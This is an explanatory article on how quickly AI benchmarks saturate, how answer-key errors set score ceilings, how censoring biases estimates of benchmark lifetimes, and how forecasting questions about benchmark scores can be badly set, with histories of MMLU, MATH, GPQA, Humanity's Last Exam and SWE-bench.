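# How quickly AI benchmarks saturate, and why forecasting questions about them resolve too soon

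## What is benchmark saturation, and what does a forecasting question about a benchmark ask?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or math problems, and the score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are near the highest achievable in practice and no longer distinguish between the best systems. Many benchmarks now saturate within a year or two of publication.

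Forecasters like benchmarks because the scores are public and numerical, so a vague question about the pace of AI can become an exact one, such as "Will any system score 80% on this test by the end of next year?" But an exact question is of little use unless its answer is uncertain when the question opens and stays uncertain for a fair part of the time that follows. Such a question is not easy to write about a test that goes from hard to nearly solved in eighteen months.

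### Why a score cannot rise for ever

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a typical example. It is a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, and random guessing earns 25%. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, and GPT-3, the best language model when MMLU appeared in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. The frontier score is the best score any system has reached by a given date, so it never falls.

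A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a system can honestly get, given the errors in the benchmark. In practice, the ceiling is below 100%, because a system that gives the right answer loses the mark if the answer key is wrong. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee puts its ceiling at around 93%.

The faults are often plain on inspection. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. One arithmetic problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are; the official answer is 2. Another begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. A question from MMLU asks about a curve but leaves out its equations. Up to 30% of the examples in the reading-comprehension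 sets had some defect. These counts are lower bounds because the method misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matches the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into later benchmarks built on them.

It would be a mistake, though, to treat the ceiling as a wall. On four of the fifteen benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues found a larger share of faulty questions than the share that leading models reportedly got wrong. The models must therefore have matched the key on some faulty questions, whether by luck, by guessing what the author meant, or by having met the answers in training. Ceilings are also estimates with errors of their own. The makers of *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, show the calculation. They put label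 accuracy at 99.3% on the 62.3% of test items where two checks agreed, and at 93.5% on the other 37.7%:

0.623 × 99.3 + 0.377 × 93.5 ≈ 97.1%.

A score well above 97.1% would mean a system was reproducing the labellers' mistakes. But the estimate is based on 197 clips and one listener, and its makers warn against treating it as a hard limit.

### Three meanings of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have no agreed test for when a benchmark is saturated. Some call it saturated once a system matches a human baseline, the score of people who took the same test. Others wait until the best AI score nears the ceiling. Vendrow and colleagues describe benchmarks on which scores start below 50% and level off at around 90–95%, after which researchers stop using them because they attribute the remaining errors to the answer key. Under a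 statistical definition, a benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the top systems.

A hypothetical benchmark, Alloy, shows how much the choice matters. It was published in January 2024 and has 500 questions on metallurgy. Human experts average 72%, and faulty questions limit the highest possible score to 95%.

| Date | Best score | Fifth-best score | Gap (points) | Gap that chance could produce (points) | Definition newly met |
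|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 18% | 11% | 7 | 4.3 | none |
| July 2024 | 46% | 38% | 8 | 6.1 | none |
| February 2025 | 74% | 61% | 13 | 5.8 | human baseline |
| September 2025 | 91% | 83% | 8 | 4.1 | within five points of the ceiling |
| May 2026 | 94% | 92% | 2 | 3.2 | top systems no longer separable |

The chance column uses the standard formula for sampling error. For two scores p and q on n questions, a gap smaller than 1.96 × √[(p(1−p) + q(1−q))/n] is compatible with two equally good systems. (The formula treats the two systems' errors as independent. Comparing them question by question would usually detect smaller differences.) Alloy's release-to-saturation time, measured from publication, is thus 13, 20 or 28 months, depending on the definition of saturation. Measuring older benchmarks by separability and newer ones by the human baseline could make this time appear to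 shorten dramatically even if it hadn't changed.

Each definition has a weakness. Akhtar and colleagues note that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. Systems that have all passed the human score may also still differ clearly from one another, as Alloy's do in February 2025. Measuring nearness to the ceiling requires knowing where the ceiling is. A definition based only on whether the top systems' scores can be told apart would count a benchmark as saturated even if the five best systems were all stuck at 30%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead. They therefore require that the top systems be inseparable and also score near the ceiling, and they build a graded saturation index from leaderboard scores. Requiring both conditions suits forecasting best, because once both are met, a new record provides almost no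 information.

A benchmark can stop ranking AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, before they have solved all its tasks, because its scoring is too coarse or inaccurate to separate them. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published runs of eight agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, the score gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten are smaller than the errors in the tests that grade them. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten have distinct contest scores but tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. Finer scoring of the existing tasks may therefore restore the ranking without a harder set.

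Systems can saturate a benchmark without mastering its tasks. After Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions they found, most of the models they tested still failed a question about whether a pen or the coffee it was used to stir "got full of ink". A saturated benchmark can still be informative. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, argued on its podcast that even a test that systems solve on the day of release is worth having, because it turns a loose impression of progress into a number.

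### The parts of a question

Most public forecasts of benchmark scores come from prediction platforms. On Metaculus, one of the best known, users submit probabilities, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the forecast. Other forecasts come from superforecasters, whom researchers selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

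Suppose that on 1 July 2024, when the record on the Alloy benchmark is 46%, a platform opens this question: "Will any AI system score at least 80% on Alloy by 31 December 2025, according to the leaderboard that its makers publish?" The threshold is 80%, and the question horizon, the time from opening to deadline, is eighteen months. The leaderboard is the source used to resolve the question, which means to settle it officially by its stated criteria.

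That wording doesn't specify whether the system may search the web, whether the best of ten attempts counts, or whether a company's reported score for an unreleased model counts. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking that a genuine clairvoyant should be able to say definitively whether the event happened, a test they credit to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. The guidelines also ask for a fallback in case the source stops publishing. This is a real risk with benchmarks. Lee observed that AI companies had stopped reporting MMLU scores by April 2026. A Metaculus administrator can resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if one of its assumptions fails, and in either case nobody receives a score.

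The same uncertainty can go into three formats:

- Yes/no by a date: "Will a system score at least 80% by 31 December 2025?" The forecast is a single probability.
- Score on a date: "What will the best score be on 31 December 2025?" The forecast is a probability distribution over scores.
- Date of a score: "When will a system first score 80%?" The forecast is a distribution over dates.

Let F(t) be the frontier score at time t, and D(s) the date on which some system first reaches score s. Because a record never falls, F(t) ≥ s exactly when D(s) ≤ t. A consistent forecaster must therefore give "at least 80% by 31 December" the same probability in the yes/no, date and score formats. But only the score question records how far past the threshold the systems went. If a system first passes 80% on Alloy in June 2025, with a score of 82%, and the record is 91% at the end of the year, the yes/no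 question resolves Yes in June and the date question resolves to that day in June, while the score question stays open until the deadline and resolves at 91%.

### When a question is mis-set

A mis-set question has a threshold or deadline that makes the answer nearly certain, or known almost at once, so forecasts on it provide little information. The undated guide *Best practices for question writing* lists a similar mistake under "failed parameter tuning", in which the writer picks values that do not maximise uncertainty. Its example is a question on whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020, when a threshold between $30 billion and $100 billion might have been interesting.

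We can use information theory to measure the loss. If a well-informed forecaster gives Yes a probability of p, the answer conveys an average of −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.08 bits when p is 99%.

Suppose that in early March 2025, when the record on Alloy is 74%, someone asks whether a system will score at least 75% by the end of 2026. A week later, a company publishes a score of 76%. The question was meant to cover 22 months, but it has already resolved, and nobody has learned anything about the end of 2026. Now suppose someone asks when a system will first score 97%. Alloy's ceiling is 95%, so this will never happen unless a system reproduces errors in the answer key. If the question is instead whether a system will score 97% by a deadline, it will resolve No however capable systems have become, and a careless reader may mistake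 this for slow progress.

A question that resolves quickly was not necessarily badly set. If the record had been 46% and a new system had jumped straight to 76%, a Yes within the week would have been real news. To judge the question, one has to know what informed people could have expected on the day it opened.

### Reading a forecaster's record

For forecasts that take the form of a distribution, the outcome percentile shows where the result fell. It is the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the value that occurred. Suppose a forecaster in July 2024 gives these chances for Alloy's record on 31 December 2025: 20% that it lies below 60%, 50% below 70%, 78% below 80% and 95% below 91%. The record turns out to be 91%, so the outcome percentile is 95, far above expectation. (The same forecast implies a 22% chance of reaching 80%, which is what she should have answered to the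 yes/no question.)

One such result proves little, because even a calibrated forecaster will see an outcome at or above the 95th percentile one time in twenty. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, so a cluster near the top is evidence that the forecasts were too low. But a single strong year for AI raises results on many benchmarks together, which makes this evidence weaker than it would be if the questions were independent. For questions about dates, progress that comes sooner than expected gives a low percentile instead.

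Some of the forecasts concern the 50% time horizon, which is a length of time rather than a percentage. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it measures the difficulty of the work, not how long a system can run unattended. The time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks only go up to a certain length. Once a system solves most of the longest ones, the results give little indication of how high its time horizon could be, and the estimate becomes very uncertain. For Claude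 Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

That limit affected a real forecast. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted what the record would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks, and nearly all of the range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles was above 16 hours. METR's update of November 2026 added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

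## Has the time from release to saturation really become shorter?

The belief that AI benchmarks saturate faster than they used to comes in large part from one chart. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) plotted the best AI scores on six well-known tests over time, with human performance set at the same level for every test. Because fixed tests no longer seemed to last, the paper argued for a platform where people keep writing new questions that current models get wrong. Other groups have since added newer tests to the chart. But six or a dozen famous tests are a tiny share of all benchmarks, and a recent test that has already saturated must have done so quickly. Both facts could make benchmark lifetimes appear to be shrinking when they are not.

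### The Dynabench chart and its successors

The six tests were MNIST (reading handwritten digits), Switchboard (transcribing telephone speech), ImageNet (recognising objects in photographs), GLUE (a collection of language tasks) and two versions of SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. To fit them on one scale, Kiela and colleagues set the first result on each test at −1 and human performance at 0. If S is the starting score, H the human score and X the score of a later system, the plotted value is

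(X − H) / |S − H|.

If the best system in a benchmark's original paper scores 60% and people score 90%, a later system that scores 80% is plotted at −10/30, or about −0.33, because it is 10 points below people and the original gap was 30 points. The curve reaches zero when a system matches the human baseline, which is easier than saturating the benchmark.

Kiela and colleagues wrote that systems once took decades to pass estimates of human performance but now routinely took a few years. Their most striking case was GLUE, which saturated within a year even though its makers had judged in 2018 that solving it was beyond the methods of the day. *Dynatask* (2022), a paper on an extension of Kiela and colleagues' platform, gives a milder contrast: several years for MNIST (1998), Switchboard (1992) and ImageNet (2009), and about a year for SQuAD (2016), GLUE (2018) and GLUE's harder replacement,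 SuperGLUE (2019). The size of the shortening therefore depends heavily on whether the older benchmarks took decades or several years, and the two papers disagree on that.

By 2023, two years after drawing their chart, Kiela and three co-authors thought it "hopelessly outdated". Their new version, Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, added language benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag, in which models choose the most likely continuation of a passage. Models had saturated SuperGLUE even faster than GLUE, but the harder tests that came next had slightly less steep curves, so the trend was not simply continuing. The team linked this to a change in testing, as researchers had begun to give models few or no worked examples of the task.

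Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses the same data, with the starting point at −100. Its twelve curves are named after abilities instead of tests. MNIST is labelled "handwriting recognition", and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because language models did badly on them, is labelled "complex reasoning". A reader may easily mistake saturating one test for mastering a whole ability. The data end in 2023, and the next update is due in January 2027. Governments' scientific advisers have also used the chart. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) added MMLU, BIG-Bench, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept all of these except MATH.

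The most recent chart of this kind is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). It covers eleven benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. The 2025 edition had eight, which Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks* lists. The 2026 edition added SWE-bench Verified, the AIME mathematics competition, and OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. The Index plots each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline and does not rescale by the starting score, so the chart shows how far below the baseline scores on each test began. On this scale, 100% means matching the human baseline, which can be less than a perfect score. The Index puts SWE-bench Verified close to 100% in 2025, while the raw scores it lists for two leading models from that autumn are about 76% and 77%.

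The Index is inconsistent about how long benchmarks last. Its chapter highlights describe evaluations meant to be hard for years as "saturated in months", but a few pages later the text puts the useful life of harder tests at "only a few years". The Index supports neither figure with a count of benchmarks and dates.

### What happens to an ordinary benchmark

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers a broader set of benchmarks. It uses results from 2008 to mid-2021 on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, taken from Papers With Code, then the largest public repository of such results. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results at three or more dates. Use was also very uneven. Among language datasets that first appeared in the repository in 2018, the most popular 22% accounted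 for half the papers.

About half of these benchmarks never observably saturated. Researchers published a score or two on each and then stopped using it. These benchmarks don't appear on charts of famous tests, and it would be odd to describe their time to saturation as short or long.

Ott and colleagues traced how the record score rose on the better-used benchmarks. They kept records with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 score curves from 654 benchmarks (a benchmark scored in several ways has several curves). A neural network then grouped the curves by shape into three clusters. The record rose more or less steadily in 460 curves, came close to its final value early and then flattened in 378, and stayed flat for a time before rising suddenly in 241. The early plateau that the Dynabench chart suggests appears in 35% of the curves.

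Even a plateau does not always mean saturation. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes: the benchmark has reached its ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. Their maps of progress cannot distinguish these causes because they show each gain as a share of the total gain between a benchmark's first and last reported results. On that scale, a benchmark that researchers abandoned at 60% ends at the same point as one they solved at 98%.

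Ott and colleagues also classed benchmarks as "disbanded" when no further results appeared from some year onward. Few were disbanded before 2020, and the number was highest in 2021, though they warn that the end of their data probably inflates that figure. A benchmark with no result in the last year on record may still get one later. They also estimated that the repository held about a third of all record-setting results, but that estimate is based on only 14 papers with such results in a sample of 365.

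Ott and colleagues concluded that a significant fraction of benchmarks quickly stagnate or saturate, and that this was especially true in the years just before their study. The claim about recent years is hard to assess from their clusters, which do not compare benchmarks by year of publication. Their filter also tends to exclude the benchmarks that saturated fastest. If systems solved a test in eight months and nobody submitted results afterwards, its record was too short to enter the analysis.

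### Why recent benchmarks always seem to die young

A more basic problem is that any average that uses only saturated benchmarks understates how long recent ones take to saturate. A test published two years ago is included only if it saturated within those two years, so the tests that will last longer are left out. Statisticians call those tests right-censored, because their endpoints have not yet been observed.

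Imagine that every benchmark lasts one, two, three, four, five or six years, each with equal chance, and that this never changes. The true mean life is 3.5 years. An analyst who looks at the end of 2026 and averages the benchmarks that have saturated so far gets these results:

| Published at the end of | Years of observation | Share already saturated | Mean life of those saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
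| 2018 | 8 | 100% | 3.5 years |
| 2020 | 6 | 100% | 3.5 years |
| 2021 | 5 | 83% | 3.0 years |
| 2022 | 4 | 67% | 2.5 years |
| 2023 | 3 | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 2024 | 2 | 33% | 1.5 years |
| 2025 | 1 | 17% | 1.0 years |

From 2020 on, the average time to saturation seems to fall by half a year with each later year of publication, though nothing about the benchmarks has changed. The same effect could have shaped the original Dynabench chart. In 2021, a benchmark published in 2018 could count as saturated only if it had taken three years or less, while MNIST could have taken more than twenty years and still been counted.

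Unsaturated benchmarks would be mostly young even if the time from release to saturation had stayed constant, because older benchmarks have had longer to saturate. In late 2025, Deveci and Ataman's *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* collected 52 benchmarks on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported scores, and counted a benchmark as saturated once any of these companies' models had reached 80%. By that definition, 27 had saturated and 25 had not. Of the unsaturated ones, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024, and only two were older than 2023. Deveci and Ataman took this as a sign of rapid saturation, but it doesn't show that benchmarks now saturate faster than they used to.

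They also wrote that models had already surpassed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, but their own percentages do not support this. Ten of the 25 unsaturated benchmarks came out before 2025. Even if all 27 saturated benchmarks did too, models had surpassed only 27 of those 37, or 73%.

### How a survival curve would correct the error

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses the unfinished cases for as long as one has watched them. For each age i, let n_i be the number of benchmarks that are still unsaturated and under observation just before that age, and d_i the number that saturate at it. The estimated share still unsaturated at age t is the product

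S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t).

Suppose six benchmarks are published at the end of 2024 and six more at the end of 2025. Each group has the lifetimes from the imaginary example, with one benchmark for each lifetime. By the end of 2026, all twelve have completed their first year, and two saturated during it, so S(1) = 10/12, or 83%. Only the older group has completed a second year. Five of its benchmarks entered that year and one saturated, a survival rate of 4/5. The estimated two-year survival rate is therefore 0.83 × 0.80, or 67%. This exactly matches the rate for the 2018 benchmarks, two of which, out of six, had saturated within two years. The naive method would have averaged only the three completed lifetimes (one, one and two years), giving a mean of 1.3 years.

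To test whether lifetimes have shortened, one would draw a separate curve for each generation of benchmarks and compare them at the same age. The curve for a young generation stops early. In the example it ends at two years, before falling to 50%, so it gives no median lifetime. The technique is routine and the software is free. lifelines' *Estimating univariate models*, part of the manual for a survival analysis library, demonstrates it with the time that political leaders spend in office. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for AI benchmarks.

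The nearest substitute is a snapshot by Akhtar and colleagues, who found that 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The difference was not statistically significant. The small gap might mean that newer tests saturate sooner. It might equally come from how they chose their sample, since they drew many of their sixty benchmarks from company reports of 2022 to 2025, and companies may have already dropped older tests that had saturated. They leave tracking scores over time to later work, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation research, treats the age trend as only suggestive.

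The Kaplan–Meier method of estimating a survival curve assumes that cases lost to follow-up have the same prospects as those that remain. This is doubtful for benchmarks because companies tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it, as Deveci and Ataman observed. If reporting stops at 88% and the analyst records the benchmark as lost to follow-up, the curve will overstate how long benchmarks last. The tests that Ott and colleagues found abandoned after one or two scores need to be counted separately, as benchmarks that ended without saturating.

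### Fame, baselines and starting scores

Besides censoring, the choice of tests affects the apparent trend, because charts favour tests on which scores have moved. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about the 2023 AI Index, a team member said that they had examined some 50 benchmarks and included just over 20. Progress on most was so slight that year that they left some out; the best ImageNet score had risen by 0.1 points. *Dynabench* itself describes ANLI, a 2020 benchmark of reasoning about pairs of sentences, but leaves it out of the six tests in its chart, where it would not have fitted the trend. People wrote ANLI's questions to fool the models of the time, and systems that scored above 90% on earlier tests of the same skill could not exceed 50% on its later rounds.

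The human baseline has also changed, but in a way that should make newer benchmarks seem to last longer. Almost any literate adult can supply the human score for handwritten digits, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* notes that the human subjects on recent benchmarks are often experts. An expert baseline takes longer to reach, so this change can't explain why newer benchmarks' lives look shorter. Neither can the switch to testing models with few or no examples, which also makes a benchmark harder to saturate. When systems passed a test quickly despite both changes, their speed is more impressive.

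Starting scores are a bigger problem because they can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first systems score 30% on one and 80% on the other. If systems gain ten percentage points a year on both, they match people after six years on the first test and after one year on the second. The Dynabench scale sets the starting score at −1 and the human score at 0 on each test, so progress on the second looks six times as fast.

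Benchmarks differ widely in how well the best models score at release. GPQA came out in November 2023, and in Epoch AI's own runs, the best model released by the end of that month scored 42% on its hardest subset, where guessing earns 25%. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from November 2024, the best model released by that month scored 2%. A low starting score leaves room for large annual gains. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the AI Index's figures of 48.9 points in one year on GPQA and 67.3 on SWE-bench. Those gains show that progress was fast, but a test that began at 40% could not have recorded a rise of 67 points.

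Benchmark designers now find it harder to set the right difficulty. Greg Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that it used to be almost too easy to build a benchmark on which models started at zero, but that designers now sometimes misjudge what models can already do. A benchmark that models solve on the day of its release saturates in zero time, so several such misjudgements in one year would lower the average time to saturation even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

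### How much of the shortening is left

Time to saturation fell too much between the older tests and the language tests of the late 2010s for censoring to explain the drop. One can check this by asking whether each benchmark saturated within two years of publication, a fixed window that treats old and new tests alike. By the cautious figures in *Dynatask*, the answer is no for MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet and yes for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. But the comparison involves only six tests, picked for their fame, and the older ones cover images and speech while the newer ones cover written language. The shortening is therefore probably real for leading benchmarks, but nobody has measured it for benchmarks in general.

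Evidence that the time has shortened further since 2019 is much weaker. GLUE and SuperGLUE lasted about a year, and several of their best-known successors lasted longer. More than two years after MMLU appeared in 2020, GPT-4 still scored about seven points below the test's estimated ceiling. Burnham estimated that GPQA lasted about two years, from late 2023 to the winter of 2025. The host of the same podcast said that most benchmarks now last months, and the very good ones a year or two. That may well be true of the typical new test, but it is an impression, and SuperGLUE would already have fitted the host's description of a very good benchmark in 2020.

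A prominent new benchmark may well saturate within two years, but forecasters have little reason to assume that each generation will saturate faster than the one before it.

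## How fast did the best-known benchmarks fall?

Scores on six famous benchmarks have risen at more varied speeds than the benchmarks' reputation for rapid saturation suggests. The best score on MMLU took more than three years to pass 90%, while the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, took fourteen months. No score has yet passed 90% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions published in January 2025. The table gives the main dates and includes a newer benchmark of unsolved mathematics for contrast.

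| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Half marks | 90%, or retirement | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9% | by March 2022 | by January 2025 | above 90% |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | June 2022 | September 2024, on a subset | at least 94.8%, on a subset |
| SWE-bench, all tasks | October 2023 | 1.96% | unclear | largely replaced by Verified | unclear |
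| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | by December 2024 | OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 | 80.9% at that point |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 42% | June 2024 | November 2025 | 96.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.0% | July 2025, with tools, text questions only | not reached | 74.2%, with tools |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | 2% | early 2026 | unclear | at least 50%, version 1 |
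| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.3% | summer 2026, version 2 | September 2026, version 2 | 97.6%, version 2 |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | early 2026 | none solved | not reached | not reached | 10 of 49 solved, half of them with human help |

A score of 50% is easier to reach on some tests than on others. MMLU and GPQA offer four choices per question, so a system that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest scores 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 50%. Guessing helps little or not at all on the other tests.

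### MMLU and MATH

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues wanted MMLU to outlast GLUE and SuperGLUE, so they made it broad. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) describes how students gathered 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from freely available sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Crowd workers scored 34.5%. The team estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where they had that figure and an educated guess elsewhere. They thought the test was "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost" because a system would need both wide knowledge and expert problem-solving to do well.

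When MMLU appeared, the highest score was already 48.9%. It came from UnifiedQA, which beat the much larger GPT-3 after its developers trained it on other question-answering data. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported 67.6% for Chinchilla, 7.6 points above its predecessor Gopher. GPT-4 came close to 90% in 2023, and by January 2025 several leading models had passed 90%. MMLU lasted about three years, a long time compared with the tests that followed.

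MATH started much lower, with the best model in the original tests scoring 6.9%. It contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a single exact answer. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) also gave 20 of the problems to a handful of university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A doctoral student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

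The paper that introduced MATH based its prediction on how slowly accuracy rose with model size. If the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to score 40%, compared with GPT-3's 1.75 × 10¹¹ or so. The paper concluded that bigger versions of existing models would "not solve our task in the foreseeable future".

Fifteen months later, in June 2022, Google reported 50.3% for Minerva, which had 540 billion parameters. The trend had implied that even a lower score would take about 10²³ times as many. Google had trained Minerva further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that earlier models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. In September 2024, OpenAI reported 94.8% for its reasoning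 model o1 on a subset of 500 problems.

Strictly, the prediction was only about size, and the same paper called for new algorithms, which Minerva and o1 arguably supplied. The mistake was to use the trend in size to predict when the benchmark would saturate. A reader in 2021 who took "foreseeable future" to mean at least five years would have been badly misled.

### Questions for experts: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

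GPQA consists of 448 questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. The "Google-proof" in its full name refers to people using a search engine, not to models. Skilled non-experts scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with free use of the web, while experts in the question's field scored 65%, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

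Model scores usually refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Because this selection favors questions that experts can answer, experts should score higher than 65% on Diamond. Comparing a model's Diamond score with the 65% figure therefore overstates the model's performance relative to experts.

In Epoch AI's own runs, the record on Diamond passed 50% in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54%. It rose to about 77% with o1 in December and to 87% with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro that November. As late as May 2026, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* still described the test as a meaningful way to tell the best systems apart.

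That was hard to defend by September. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, lists six recent models with Diamond scores from 92.6% to 96.0%. Diamond has 198 questions, so by the sampling formula used earlier for Alloy, two equally good systems at this level could differ by about 4.5 points. The six scores span 3.4 points, so GPQA Diamond is saturated even by the strict definition of Akhtar and colleagues.

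Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions on over a hundred subjects, competing for $500,000 in prizes. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test, and 2,500 made the final set.

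This selection partly explains the low first scores. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%, and the smaller o3-mini got 13.4%, counting only the questions without images. A test built from questions that current models fail will start near zero however well the next generation does on it, and Phan and colleagues warned against reading much into small score changes at that level.

They were also unusually aware that the test might not last long. They noted in their paper that models often go from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time. They called it "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of 2025, but did not predict it.

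Whether the prediction came true depends on the test conditions. In July 2025, xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model at once, but the system could search the web and run code, and the score covered only text questions. The ordinary Grok 4 scored about 25.4%, according to *ReThinker* (2026). In November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. On the full set without tools, scores were still some way below 50% at the end of the year.

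For once, progress was slower than the exam's makers had allowed for. Scores with tools have kept climbing since. In September 2026, OpenAI listed 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Nearly two years after the exam's release, the leading models' scores still differ widely.

### SWE-bench and its subset

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can repair real software. It started from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that fixed a reported problem and came with tests. A model receives the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. When given the files the human programmer had edited, it still solved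 only 4.8%.

Jimenez and colleagues called their benchmark "sustainable" and expected it to be useful for measuring progress "in the long term" because it was difficult. They worried more that it would discourage people than that it would be solved too soon, and they offered an easier set of 300 tasks. They also expected it to last because anyone could keep adding tasks from new repairs, but companies settled on a fixed subset.

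That subset was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks and 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested were kept. GPT-4o scored 33% on it at release. This score is not directly comparable to Claude 2's 1.96% the year before, because the subset leaves out many vague or impossible tasks and GPT-4o worked inside better supporting software. By December 2024, OpenAI had reported 71.7% for a preview of its o3 model.

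Progress then slowed, with the record rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem report didn't mention. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

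The audit implies a rough ceiling of 83.6%, the score of a system that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones, which number about 82 of the 500 (16.4%). The record of 80.9% is close to that. But OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible, and that each of the three models it probed could recall details of some published solutions. Some of the 80.9% therefore reflects memory, and 83.6% was not a firm limit. The benchmark stopped being a useful measure while its official score was still well below 90%.

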